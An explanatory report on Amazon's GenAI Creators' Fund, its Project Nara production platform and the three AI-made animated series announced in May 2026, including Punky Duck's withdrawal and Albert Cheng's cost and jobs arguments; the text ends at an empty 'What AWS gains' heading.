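# Amazon's GenAI Creators' Fund and Its Three AI-Made Animated Series

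## What Amazon announced and what became of the three series

The GenAI Creators' Fund is an Amazon programme that helps selected filmmakers, online creators and startups make film and television with generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce new images, video, sound or text from instructions and examples. Two parts of Amazon run the fund together. Amazon MGM Studios makes films and series, many for Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business, rents out computing power and software over the internet. They announced the fund on 27 May 2026 and on the same day presented three animated series from it, all for Prime Video: *Cupcake & Friends*, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* and *Punky Duck*. Two days later the creator of *Punky Duck* pulled out. As of December 2026, the other two series have no premiere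 date.

Amazon made the announcement at AI on the Lot, a yearly Los Angeles conference on AI in film and television. The conference was held in Culver City on 27 and 28 May, according to the organisers' event page. It was the fourth edition, and the organisers claim, in Curious Refuge's *AI on the Lot 2026*, that dozens of AI studios and startups began with a first meeting there. Amazon MGM Studios supported the conference, which took place on the studio's lot and at the nearby Culver Theater, according to Screen Global Production's *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference* (2026). The organisers counted 2,460 attendees, up from 1,256 in 2025 and 600 in 2023, the first year.

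Amazon staff had also spoken at the 2025 edition about their use of generative AI. TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* took this as a sign of how far Hollywood had moved since studio executives sat in the audience and quietly took notes. In 2026, the opening session was led by Albert Cheng, the head of AI Studios, the Amazon MGM Studios division that builds AI production tools and runs the projects made with them. Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* described a crowd made up mostly of AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the business, who applauded him warmly. The makers of the three series joined the session and urged artists to learn the tools. "The secret sauce is humans," said Jorge R. Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*. The reception outside the event was less warm.

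### How the fund works

In its press release, which TV Series Finale quotes at length, Amazon offers support to three groups. Professional filmmakers get help developing "GenAI workflows", which in practice means working out which production steps to give to AI tools and how to fit those steps to the rest. Creators who have built very large audiences on digital platforms but have never had professional production tools can receive grants for shorts and for proofs of concept, which are small trial pieces that show whether an idea or a technique works. Startups that build production software get access to the expertise of Amazon MGM Studios and AWS, whose staff can check a product against the demands of real filmmaking.

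The release mentions grants for only one of these groups, but some of the coverage blurred this. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* reported that startups would get "the same service" as the creators. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* reported that the fund would give money to filmmakers, creators and startups alike. Amazon does open the release by promising tools and funding for creators "of all styles and backgrounds", which could be read loosely to include software companies. But where Amazon sets out the terms, it offers startups only expertise and a test of their products on real work. That may be worth more than a small grant to a young company trying to sell to studios, since it could show other customers that a major studio had tried its product.

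Besides money, the chosen creators get access to Project Nara, the studio's AI production platform, where a team can generate and edit video, leave comments and track progress. Amazon reserves the platform for its own studio and creators in the fund. According to Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, Amazon says it wants to support previsualization (rough versions of scenes that a director uses to plan the final ones), asset generation (making characters, props and backgrounds) and production workflows in general.

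AWS has its own reasons to take part in the fund, since Project Nara runs on AWS and each production made with it also demonstrates Amazon's cloud. TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund* reported that Samira Bakhtiar, who manages AWS's media, games and sports business, mentioned the fund alongside AWS's partnerships with the generative AI companies Luma and fal, and described them all as parts of one "ecosystem" that AWS is building.

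Amazon has not disclosed the size of the grants, as The Decoder noted. The release, as the trade press carried it, also does not give the fund's total, the number of places, how to apply or who chooses the participants. Nor does it say who owns the characters and the finished work, which a creator's lawyer would look for first. According to Creative Tech Orbit, Cheng stressed on stage that Project Nara tracks human input and where material comes from so that somebody can copyright the result and earn money from it, but he does not seem to have said who that would be.

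The first three projects also don't match the description of the grants, which pay for shorts and trials by internet creators without professional tools. All three are series, and their makers are a production company with a publicly traded parent, a former president of entertainment at Nickelodeon and an Emmy-winning director who has made a Netflix series. Only *Love, Diana Music Hunters* involves a YouTube star, and she has a company behind her. Amazon describes the three as "originating from" the fund and as greenlit, which means a studio has decided to pay for them to be made. It is unclear whether any of them received a grant of the kind described in the release, or whether Amazon applied the fund's name to work that AI Studios already had under way. Amazon unveiled the fund and its first results on the same morning, which suggests that at least the first selection happened in private.

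### The three series

*Cupcake & Friends* comes from BuzzFeed Studios, the production arm of the internet publisher BuzzFeed. A cupcake and her friends hold a sleepover, and one surprise after another disrupts it. Amazon credits only BuzzFeed Studios in the release, but Kotaku pointed out that the series draws on the work of the artist Loryn Brantz, who invented the character and has since called for a boycott.

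*Love, Diana Music Hunters* comes from Albie Hecht, chief content officer of pocket.watch, a children's media company that builds shows around YouTube performers. Hecht is a former Nickelodeon executive whom Amazon's release credits with developing *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The title's Diana is a pocket.watch partner and, in Amazon's words, "the most followed girl in the world on YouTube". The series follows a young K-pop band that travels through space to Planet Goo, where it has to play a concert to bring back the music and save the planet's aliens. Kotaku wrote that the show "looks awfully familiar", presumably a reference to Netflix's 2025 hit *KPop Demon Hunters*.

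*Punky Duck* was the only one of the three without an existing character or a star behind it. It follows a punk duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, who try to do the right thing and mostly fail in an exaggerated Los Angeles full of alien invasions, giant monsters, criminal robots and telenovela-style family quarrels. Gutierrez had directed the animated feature *The Book of Life* and created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix. Cartoon Brew, an animation trade site, was not surprised that content farms and former studio executives were taking up generative AI, but had not expected it of a filmmaker with Gutierrez's record of speaking up for artists. According to Bleeding Cool's summary, Gutierrez said the project was an experiment in keeping artists in control of the new technology, and that it got an original series greenlit quickly.

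A studio can judge the appeal of a famous YouTube child from her follower count, and BuzzFeed had a character to offer, but an original duck has nothing comparable to show. A quick and presumably cheap way to show a studio a finished sample is therefore most useful to someone in Gutierrez's position.

All three look like shows for children, and Creative Tech Orbit called them "kids series", but Amazon did not give an age range, episode count or episode length. TheWrap's report included a still from *Punky Duck* supplied by Amazon, so the studio had at least some finished images by late May.

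### From test to order

AI Studios was still new at the time. Realscreen's *AI in Action*, the programme entry for a panel on the biblical drama *House of David*, described the division as "newly launched". Cheng was due to speak on the panel at an industry summit on 4 February 2026. Early that year, the studio tested its tools in a closed beta, open only to invited users. Cheng discussed the beta at AI on the Lot, but Creative Tech Orbit's report of the session does not say when the beta took place.

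According to The Decoder, which cites Variety and Amazon MGM, the studio then gave each of the three teams five weeks to make a pilot, and meant the deadline to prove that AI production is far faster than traditional production. A pilot is a short or first episode that shows a studio what a series would be like before it orders one. Some reports give eight weeks instead. The press release text carried by TV Series Finale and TV Technology gives no production time. The two figures may cover different stages of the work, for instance with and without writing and design, but Amazon does not appear to have published a schedule that would confirm this.

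Even taken at face value, the five-week figure covers only the time the studio allotted for making a pilot. It does not include the months or years in which someone first thought up the characters, and it does not show how long a full season would take. It also leaves out the size of the teams, and five weeks would tell a producer much about cost only if the team was small, say four people rather than sixty. Cheng told Variety, according to The Decoder, that every one of the projects uses human actors and voice talent, so the work was not all done by machine.

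By the time of the announcement the pilots had evidently satisfied the studio. The Decoder described all three series as already in production.

The dates, in order:

- 4 February 2026: the Realscreen panel with Cheng, as head of a "newly launched" AI Studios.
- Early 2026: the closed beta of the studio's AI tools, followed by the pilots.
- 27 May: Amazon announces the fund, Project Nara and the three series on the first day of AI on the Lot.
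- 29 May: Gutierrez leaves the programme.
- 4 August: BuzzFeed, under new management, reports a quarterly loss and a round of cost cuts.
- 27 October: The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication, reports that Prime Video is streaming an AI-made series from Turkey.

### Where the series stand in December 2026

Only *Punky Duck*'s fate is more or less known. "I will not be making a Punky Duck series," Gutierrez wrote on social media on Friday 29 May, in a statement that also apologised to those he had upset. Amazon had not commented when Jamie Lang, the publisher of Cartoon Brew, reported the withdrawal. Because Gutierrez ended the project and Amazon did not, the studio could in principle carry on with another director if its contract gave it the rights to the character. The ownership terms are secret, so outsiders cannot rule this out. There is no sign that Amazon has tried, and doing so would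 probably revive the anger that drove Gutierrez out.

The latest information on *Love, Diana Music Hunters* comes from the conference. Screen Global Production reported that Hecht told a panel there, "We're hiring." This fits a series going into production, but he was speaking generally about the opportunities in AI animation and may have meant pocket.watch as a whole.

BuzzFeed, which is making *Cupcake & Friends*, has changed leadership in the past year. Byron Allen is now chairman and chief executive, and Jonah Peretti, who co-founded the company, is President of BuzzFeed AI. In its second-quarter results, BuzzFeed (2026) reported revenue of $36.3 million, down 21.8% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $11.8 million. Allen called the old cost structure "unsustainable" and said the company had recently made significant cuts. The part of the business that includes the studio's films and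 television projects brought in $10.0 million, down 6.5% from a year earlier. The results do not mention *Cupcake & Friends*, which is unsurprising because a quarterly report would not normally cover a small animated order without a premiere date. BuzzFeed still has some reason to want the series finished, since it is short of money and has put its co-founder in charge of AI.

No outlet appears to have reported a premiere date, trailer or cancellation for either series, and Amazon does not seem to have named a second round of projects from the fund. Six months without news is rather long for a programme whose selling point is a pilot in five weeks, though it is not long for animation, where a series can easily take two years.

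In October, before its own fund had delivered a series, Prime Video was already streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-episode melodrama from the Turkish production company Ay Yapım (Barmack, 2026, *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*). AI did much of the visual work, and Amazon released the series worldwide alongside its conventional shows. Barmack does not connect the series with the GenAI Creators' Fund.

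## How Project Nara works

Project Nara connects a production's artists to a changing set of AI models. Cheng argues that it is needed because companies built today's video generators for social media, which makes them poor tools for film and television. A series has to keep each character's appearance and movement consistent through hundreds of shots. According to The Decoder, Amazon believes the platform can fix many common faults, such as characters that change between shots, choppy motion and breaks in continuity. Creators also complain about poor control. Cheng said, "AI will not do what you want it to do."

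### Why ordinary video generators go wrong

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until the result is a clip that fits a written description and often a reference picture. Many different badgers fit the description "a badger in a red scarf", and each clip starts from different noise, so the badger tends to look slightly different from clip to clip. A reference picture narrows the range, but it shows the badger from only one side, and the model fills in the rest. Newer generators accept several pictures at once, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

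Motion goes wrong for a related reason. The model has learned from training clips how pictures tend to change from one frame to the next, but the badger has no underlying skeleton, so a leg can stretch or jump. Generators also usually build a scene from short clips. Unless somebody feeds the end of one clip into the next, the model has no information about where the badger stood, how fast it was moving or which way the scarf hung. All of this is also hard to direct with words. An animator who wants an elbow ten degrees higher can't easily get it by rewording the request, and the next attempt may change the face as well.

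Amazon ran into these faults on its own film *Flicker*, an animated short by FuzzyPixel, a creative team inside the studio. The crew painted the main artwork and built 3D characters, props and sets by hand. They used the artwork to fine-tune AI models, which means training existing models further on a small set of examples, and used the 3D material to steer the results. They expected to get finished pictures very quickly, but the director, Cris Fudge, said in Amazon's own account of the production that "there was always random drift in the AI output". The crew spent more and more time cleaning up mistakes by hand.

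Seungbae Bang, a scientist at the studio, partly fixed the problem by matching the AI output to the states of each character's rig, the digital skeleton that an animator uses to pose a 3D figure. The animators could then control poses much more precisely, and Fudge said the method "significantly reduced" the drift. Amazon's account is promotional and gives no figures, but a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own tools, and no other public account describes as concretely how Amazon's artists work with its models. Amazon does not name Nara in it, but credits *Flicker* with helping to define a production service whose features closely match Nara's.

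The visual style of a series can also hide faults. *Punky Duck* had a stop-motion style (Masunaga, 2026, *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*). Real stop-motion is slightly jerky, so viewers might not have noticed choppy movement that would have spoiled a smoother style.

### The workspace, the tools and the agents

Besides video generation, editing and comments, Nara's shared workspace covers early ideas, character and prop creation, and "pipeline orchestration", according to Amazon's job advertisement for an engineering manager. Orchestration presumably means passing each piece of work to the next step in the right order. This is probably as useful as generating video, because a generator can produce forty takes of a shot in an afternoon and the team has to keep track of which one the director approved.

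The workspace connects to software that studios already use:

- Maya is a 3D program in which artists model, rig and animate characters.
- Blender is a free, open-source program for much the same work.
- Nuke combines separately made layers, such as a character, rain and a background, into one picture.
- Unreal Engine is a game engine that draws 3D scenes instantly. On its virtual stage in Culver City, Amazon uses it to create the moving backdrops on a wall of screens.
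- Adobe's programs cover image editing, motion graphics and video editing.

Amazon also lists Adobe Animate and Storyboard Pro, which artists use for 2D animation and storyboarding, in an advertisement for a software engineer. The studio seems to want Nara to handle 2D animation as well as 3D.

Amazon says Nara links these programs to "AI production agents". An agent is software in which an AI model carries out several steps towards a goal and operates other programs along the way. An agent linked to Blender might open a scene, place a camera and prepare the file for an animator, but Amazon has not published an example of what Nara's agents do. AWS has demonstrated agents that work with Blender through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside programs, but it did not say the demonstration showed how Nara works.

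According to the release carried by TV Technology, the agents "carry full creative context across titles", and the platform has a "compounding intelligence" that makes each production faster than the one before. Amazon's advertisement for a knowledge manager describes a process run by people rather than models that improve by themselves. The person hired would collect test results, methods and lessons from each production, turn them into guides and add them to a "knowledge layer" for later teams. The plan is sensible, but its success depends on busy crews taking the time to write things down.

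Carrying material from one title to the next becomes awkward when a creator leaves. Gutierrez left after his team made the *Punky Duck* pilot during the beta. Amazon does not appear to have said whether the show's drawings, settings or any fine-tuned models remain on the platform, or whether a departing creator can have them deleted.

### How the platform chooses a model

Nara is model-agnostic and sends each task to the AI model that suits it best. Amazon's reason is that no single model can keep characters consistent, make motion smooth and preserve continuity from shot to shot. One model might be better at faces and another at water. The studio also doesn't have to depend on one supplier, which is useful when the best video model changes every few months.

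Moving work between models can bring back the drift that Nara is supposed to remove, because two models given the same badger will draw it differently. Rigs and fine-tuning would have to keep the character consistent from one model to the next. Amazon does not discuss this problem. It also has not published its routing rules or said whether artists can override the platform's choice of model.

Some of the models come from other companies, but the release does not name them. AWS's partnerships with Luma and fal don't identify them, since Amazon has not said that Nara uses either company, and fal hosts many other companies' models. In February, Cheng said that AI-made content must not be absorbed into other AI models, according to The Independent's *Amazon will use AI to speed up TV and film production*. A studio runs that risk when it sends an unreleased character to an outside company's model.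 Amazon could forbid the supplier to train on it, or run the model where the supplier cannot see the data, but it has not said which it does.

The rest are Amazon's own. In the software engineer advertisement, Amazon calls its animation models "Genies" and mentions "copilots", or AI assistants, for live action and visual effects. AI Studios trains and runs its models on an internal system named CreativeFlux. According to Amazon's advertisement for a machine learning engineer, engineers prepare the data, fine-tune image, video and audio models, and build automatic tests to catch worse-performing new versions before they reach the artists. People review the results where necessary.

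Amazon says it trained its in-house models on the studio's "existing IP", meaning films, series and characters it holds the rights to. Creative Tech Orbit reported that Project Nara itself was trained on that material, but Project Nara also uses outside models. The library would also have been of limited help to the first three series because it would not have included new characters such as BuzzFeed's cupcake or the punk duck, so each team presumably had to supply pictures of its own characters.

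"Trained on" could mean that Amazon built a model from scratch using only its own library, or that it used the library to fine-tune a general model already trained on a far larger collection. Fine-tuning seems more likely for most of the Genies, because even a big studio's catalogue is small compared with the collections used to train general video generators, and the *Flicker* crew used fine-tuning. Amazon has not said which general models, if any, it started from.

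### What the end of Nova Reel and Canvas may mean

Amazon's own Nova family, which includes the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas, was one possible starting point. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was scaling back both, along with other Nova models. They stay online for existing customers, but Amazon no longer actively develops them, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. Some of the affected models have firm end dates on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing AI models, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Amazon is focusing on a single new model, which was due at AWS's re:Invent conference, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*.

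Amazon's published descriptions of Nara do not mention Nova, so the decision may not directly affect the platform. If Nara did send some tasks to Reel or Canvas, Amazon can send them to other models, and a model-agnostic design makes that fairly easy. Switching would be harder if a Genie were a fine-tuned version of Reel, because engineers would eventually have to repeat the training on a new base model, and the characters in a series halfway through production could look slightly different.

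The larger effect is probably on Amazon's independence. In May, Bakhtiar described Amazon as having "the only end-to-end AI content creation ecosystem in the industry". Two months later, news came that Amazon had stopped developing its own general video generator. Unless the new model can also make video, or AI Studios trains a strong generator itself, Nara will rely more on other companies to turn instructions into video.

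### What provenance tracking records

Provenance tracking keeps a running record of which people, tools and source materials produced each part of a work. Amazon calls Nara's version "complete" but does not appear to have published a sample. To be useful, the entry for a shot would have to show who drew the character, which model and version generated each take, what instructions and pictures the artist supplied, and who altered the result. Keeping this record by hand across half a dozen programs would be tedious, and people would forget entries. A workspace that all the work passes through can log most of it automatically. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reports that Cheng considers "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" necessary for copyright, and the log would also be evidence of those inputs.

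The record begins only when material enters the platform. For a clip from an outside model, it can show the model's name, the artist's instructions and the date. It cannot show which films, drawings or photographs were used to train the model, because only the developer has that information. Even an accurate log for every frame of *Cupcake & Friends* could therefore leave open whether the model was trained on artists' work without their consent. The same gap exists for a Genie if Amazon fine-tuned it from another developer's model. Amazon could close the gap by using only models trained from scratch on material it had the right to use, or by getting full training records from its suppliers, but it has announced neither.

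### One shot, from drawing to finished frame

Amazon has not published a step-by-step account of any shot made on Nara, so the following example uses an invented one. The order of work follows the production of *Flicker* where possible, with the routing, review and record-keeping that Amazon has announced for Nara. In the three-second shot, a badger slips on a wet railway platform and grabs a lamp post.

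| Step | What a person does | What a model or other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An artist draws the badger from several sides and with several expressions. | No AI model is necessary. |
| 3D character | A character artist builds the badger in Maya or Blender and gives it a rig. | The program stores the shape and the skeleton. |
| Fine-tuning | The team chooses drawings that show the badger correctly. | Training software adjusts an image or video model to reproduce its look. |
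| Planning | The director decides the framing. An animator poses the rig for the start, the slip and the grab. | The 3D program shows a rough version. |
| Generation | An artist writes the instructions and attaches the poses and drawings. | Nara routes the task to a model, which generates the clip. |
| Review | The director rejects a take in which the scarf changes sides. An artist asks for another or repaints the scarf. | The model generates a new take. |
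| Finishing | An artist uses Nuke to combine the badger, the rain and the station. The director approves the result. | Nuke produces the finished frames, and Nara records the steps. |

In this version, the model's one large job is to turn poses and drawings into finished moving pictures. In ordinary 3D animation, artists would spend much of their time on the movement between the main poses, on surfaces and on lighting, and computers would then draw each frame. The time saved on that work has to exceed the time spent preparing the fine-tuning and rejecting or repairing bad takes. A crew that gets a good clip on the second attempt saves a lot of time, but one that needs thirty attempts and two days of repainting may not save any.

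Real productions could divide the work differently. A team might skip the 3D character and give the model only drawings. This would be quicker, but the team would not have a rig like the one that finally let the *Flicker* crew control its characters. An AI agent might also do some of the planning.

### The beta test

Amazon planned to open a closed beta to industry partners in March 2026 and expected results by May, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). On 10 March the studio posted a job advertisement, *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026), for someone to handle all requests from Nara's users. Cheng compared the studio to a startup because it was then so small, and most of its staff were engineers and scientists. It was also working with the *Maleficent* director Robert Stromberg, the actor Kunal Nayyar and the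 former Pixar animator Colin Brady to learn how best to use the tools. Amazon did not name any of them as a maker of the three series it announced in May.

Masunaga reported that Amazon chose the three series from animated shorts the testers made, which makes the beta a competition as well as a software test. Amazon does not appear to have disclosed how many teams took part, and three successes out of four would be much better evidence for the platform than three out of thirty. It also has not described the shorts it turned down, which would show the platform's remaining faults most clearly. Nara was still in beta when the conference ended.

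### Plans for live action, and what Amazon has not shown

Amazon wants Nara to do more than animation. In the advertisement for the engineering manager, Amazon wrote that productions "across Live Action, Animation, and franchise work run on Nara today", but it didn't name any. For live action, the platform has a "camera-to-cloud data bridge", which sends data recorded on set to the cloud for the people and models that later work on the pictures.

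Amazon also advertised for a manager to deliver live-action, visual effects and "digital second unit" productions. A second unit is a smaller crew that films scenery, stunts and other shots that don't need the main actors. Amazon does not define the digital version, but it would presumably generate some of that footage. The manager would check that new features suit the way effects supervisors approve shots, so people would still make the final decision about what goes into a film.

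Amazon's *Principal, Creative Exec, AI STUDIO* describes a job setting the standard for "final pixel delivery" in live-action projects made with generative AI. In effects work, final pixels are the images that viewers see, so they must be much better than the rough pictures used to plan a scene. The studio already had some experience. For the second season of *House of David*, the director Jon Erwin mixed AI imagery with filmed footage in the battle scenes. Axios reported in March that the studio was using AI to map scenes before filming and to support effects afterwards. The reports do not credit Nara with any of this work, so they do not show that the platform can do it.

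Job advertisements are decent evidence of what a company intends but weak evidence of what its software can do, because they are written to make a job sound exciting. Amazon's wording also varies. In the May release, Amazon wrote that Nara "integrates" AI agents with Maya, Blender and the other programs. In its later account of *Flicker*, it wrote that it "is building" a service that "will connect" AI tools with the same programs. Two writers may simply have chosen different tenses, or some of the connections may have been unfinished.

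Amazon may eventually open Nara to people beyond its own studio and a few chosen creators. It sought a marketing manager to create demand for the platform across "the broader creative industry", in a job where "the long-term strategy is not yet defined". Amazon also advertised for an education lead at AI Studios to arrange live demonstrations for visiting filmmakers.

The public has seen much less. Amazon has released a teaser for *Flicker* and at least one still from *Punky Duck*, but does not appear to have published any of the three pilots, a full recording of somebody making a shot on Nara or a list of the models it uses. A teaser can show that the finished characters look consistent, but not how many takes the crew threw away or how much an artist repainted. Those figures would show whether Nara has solved the control problem or whether skilled people still have to correct its output.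 Amazon probably has some of them, since it advertised for a programme manager whose duties include tracking the platform's effect on costs and schedules.

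## Amazon's case for making series with AI

Amazon argues that Prime Video needs a steady supply of new programmes, which are slow and expensive to make. If AI makes each one much cheaper, the company says, it can make more of them with the same money, take more creative risks and employ more people, many of them in Los Angeles. Albert Cheng has made most of this case, and he has made bolder claims over time.

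### How AI Studios began

Cheng joined Amazon in 2015 as chief operating officer of Amazon Studios and later co-headed its television business, according to *Albert Cheng*, a profile by CAPE, an organisation for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in entertainment. He was running Prime Video in the United States when his boss, Mike Hopkins, gave him a new job in August 2025. *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role* (Walsh, 2025) reported the change on 29 August. According to IBC, a broadcasting trade site, Hopkins told staff in a memo that Cheng would lead investment in AI tools for filmmakers and help "create even more high-quality content for customers".

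Reuters reported that AI Studios launched that August, while Cheng told Masunaga that it started "last fall". Both could be right if Cheng got the assignment in August and put the division together over the following months.

In a February 2026 Reuters interview carried by The Independent, Cheng's economic reason was that films and series cost so much to make that "it really is hard to take great risk". He was cautious about jobs, saying only that AI would not replace what people bring to the work. In May he said at AI on the Lot that the technology would not eliminate jobs (Philstar, 2026). In an interview Masunaga published in June, he said it "actually creates more jobs".

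### More shows for the same money

The full argument has eight steps, and Amazon has evidence for only some of them.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Prime Video needs more original programmes. | Amazon's business judgement |
| High budgets and long gaps between seasons limit the supply. | Experience with existing series |
| AI makes each show much cheaper. | Some finished scenes and quick pilots; the figures for whole shows are forecasts |
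| Viewers accept the result. | Forecast |
| Amazon spends the savings on more shows. | Cheng's word that this is already happening |
| More shows allow more risks and new voices. | Three orders, one of which fell through |
| More productions mean more jobs. | Forecast |
| The work returns to Los Angeles. | Forecast, with a request for tax incentives |

Cheng used *Fallout*, Prime Video's series based on the video games, as an example of the gaps between seasons. He said at the television market NATPE early in 2026 that big shows like it take 24 months to produce, and that in that time "you have pretty severe audience attrition". The trade magazine Broadcast reported that he considered such gaps "not economically viable". A new season may cost as much as the last one, but by then some viewers have forgotten the plot or cancelled their subscriptions. According to IBC, the research firm Ampere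 found that viewers across streaming services wait longer than ever for shows to return.

Cheng told Masunaga that he thinks AI can get a show to "half the cost" or "almost a fifth of the cost". In March he told Axios that the studio could "fit five movies into what we would typically spend on one", which roughly matches the more optimistic figure.

He has not said which costs the figures include. AI does not lower a star's fee or the price of a script, so a show's cost could fall to a fifth of its present level only if at least four fifths of the budget goes on work that AI can make cheaper. That is conceivable for animation or a fantasy series full of effects, but much harder to imagine for a drama with two actors and one set.

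Amazon's results so far mostly concern speed. Gutierrez said he was used to spending two years on a pilot, but that Amazon ordered *Punky Duck* after two months, according to Newswav's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series*. His figure is close to the eight weeks in some reports, but others say five, and Cheng was vague on stage: "I think we gave them only like five weeks to make something". A faster pilot usually saves some money, but nobody has published the budgets. The cheaper battle scenes in the second season of *House of David* are stronger evidence of a saving, though only for one kind of scene.

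Lower costs would also change which scripts a studio can consider. In his conference speech, Cheng described an executive who loves a script but turns it down because one space battle would cost $20 million an episode. He argued that AI would make such a series possible and open the industry to people kept out by "the hard cost of making things." He also expected studios to depend less on already famous characters and stories. Next TMT's *Amazon AI chief Albert Cheng to Hollywood* summed up the plan as more attempts, or "shots" on goal.

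Making several cheap series instead of one expensive one appeals to a streaming service because it can improve the odds of a hit. If one expensive show had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, five cheap ones with the same odds would give Amazon about a 41% chance of at least one. Even if the cheap shows were worse and each had only a 5% chance, the combined chance would still be about 23%, so AI would not have to make good television every time. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the five shows succeed or fail independently, which five similar cartoons might not.

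The first orders only weakly support the claim about new voices. Even *Punky Duck*, the most original of the three, came from a well-established creator, who has since left.

The plan also depends on Amazon continuing to spend. Next TMT's Daniel Frankel observed that Cheng seemed to assume the company would go on paying more than $22 billion a year for video and music when it could keep the savings as profit. Cheng argues that Prime Video needs the extra shows, and he told Axios that the studio was already putting its savings into more content. In November, Amazon (2026) said it had doubled its investment in cast and crew since buying MGM in 2022. That suggests the studio was still expanding, but most of those years came before AI Studios existed, and the increase doesn't commit Amazon to spending as much once shows are cheap to make.

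### Whether viewers would notice

Cheap shows help Prime Video only if people watch them. Cheng said at NATPE that the aim was "not wanting the audience to know there is a difference" between programmes made with and without AI. By May he was more confident, saying the industry was moving beyond the "uncanny valley", according to Hayes in *Amazon MGM Studios VP Albert Cheng*. The term describes the unease people feel when an artificial human looks almost real but slightly wrong, perhaps because the skin is too smooth or the eyes do not quite focus. Mars Mag's *Amazon’s Next Big Bet* calls the feeling "a slight revulsion".

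The three series are a weak test of this claim. Viewers don't expect a cupcake or a duck to look human, and the K-pop band in *Love, Diana Music Hunters* is a cartoon too. That makes stylised animation a sensible place to start. A realistic drama with generated close-ups of faces would be a much harder test.

### Smaller crews and more of them

Cheng accepts that AI productions will have smaller crews. Masunaga asked him about this, noting that some of the crews he had mentioned had more than 100 people, but earlier crews would have been much larger. He replied that the studio would make more productions in less time, so jobs would come up more often and "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". He added that experienced people who learn the tools become more valuable.

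This depends on how one counts jobs, because faster turnover can raise the number of jobs without giving anyone more work or pay. A camera operator who works on four ten-week productions fills four jobs, but works the same forty weeks as one who fills a single job on a forty-week production.

Counting wages avoids this problem. Suppose a studio spends $100 million a year on series, including $60 million on wages. If it makes five times as many shows with the same budget and wage share, it still pays $60 million in wages. If AI shifts spending from wages to computing and wages fall to 40% of the budget, crews earn $40 million in total, however many shows the studio makes. Total pay grows only if the budget or the share spent on wages rises.

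Cheng's argument is therefore strongest if Amazon's spending grows. If cheap shows attract enough viewers, Amazon may spend $200 million instead of $100 million, and then even the lower share would pay for more work than before. Companies often buy more of something when it gets cheaper and is profitable. But Cheng usually talks about spending the same amount of money, and more work does not follow from that assumption.

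Amazon's staff cuts made the message harder to believe. The Independent reported in February that the company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, some of them at Prime Video, and had named AI's successes among the reasons. Broadcast, however, reported that Amazon had not directly tied the latest 16,000 cuts to its investment in AI. The cuts affected office jobs rather than film crews, but Frankel thought at least some people in Cheng's audience must have had them in mind.

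### People in charge

Cheng says that people will make the decisions. "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments, among others," he told Axios. He told Masunaga that the biggest misconception about AI is that it can make things without people. He said that it "can't make decisions" and that a person remains responsible for the result. He presumably means creative decisions, since Nara automatically selects the model for each task.

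He ties copyright to human input, which gives him a commercial reason to keep this promise and makes it more credible than goodwill alone would. It does not guarantee large crews, because a single artist might supply the human input for a scene that once employed twenty.

He also told the conference that "AI is addictive" and warned against letting "our brains go to waste", according to Philstar.

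The promise to use human performers applies to what Amazon MGM Studios makes, but Prime Video also buys programmes from others. One of these programmes is *Castle Walls*, which Brower (2026) called "fully AI-generated" in *Amazon's First AI-Made TV Show; Netflix's Next Film Boss*.

### Los Angeles and the tax proposal

At AI on the Lot, Cheng presented AI as a way to bring production back to Los Angeles. Los Angeles County lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, about a quarter of its entertainment workforce, according to federal figures cited by The Ankler.

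He reasons that AI production can happen on a soundstage, a soundproofed hall built for filming. The city already has these stages, along with technology companies and experienced crews. "We don't need to go to London," he told Masunaga. If software can generate a desert or a medieval city behind the actors, the crew has less reason to travel to one.

But London also has soundstages, and software can generate the same desert there. AI removes one reason to leave Los Angeles but does little to offset cheaper labour or better tax breaks elsewhere. The argument also barely applies to the fund's first series, because animators do not need a soundstage and can work almost anywhere.

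As a solution, Cheng urged the industry to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives", Creative Tech Orbit reported. He complained that existing programmes favour very large productions and asked how the industry could "get incentives for smaller crews". He told Masunaga that Amazon has talked to "a number of bodies" about extending the criteria, but asked, "who's going to take the ball?" He does not appear to have named those bodies or published a draft proposal with a rate, a minimum budget or a definition of AI-assisted work.

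Production incentives commonly return part of what a producer spends locally. At a rate of 25%, a show that spends $10 million on eligible local costs gets $2.5 million back. If AI cuts that spending to $2 million, the show gets $500,000, and a programme with a high minimum budget would give it nothing. So Cheng has a fair point about small productions. But governments usually defend these incentives as a way to create local jobs, and he is asking for help with a method that needs fewer people per show. A credit based on local wages would suit both aims better than one that also pays for computing, because that money could go to a data centre in another state.

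Amazon made a broader case for AI in London four months after the conference. "AI is the next shift. And I believe it's the biggest yet," Kelly Day, Prime Video's head of international, told the Royal Television Society's convention on 29 September, as Priestley (2026) reported in *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries*. Amazon was the convention's principal sponsor, and one of its executives, Tara Erer, chaired the event, according to IBC. Pennington (2026), in *RTS Convention*, wrote that the future of public service media took precedence and that AI was "largely sidelined". Still, Day's speech shows that the case for AI had spread beyond Cheng's division to the people who run Prime Video abroad.

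### What AWS gains

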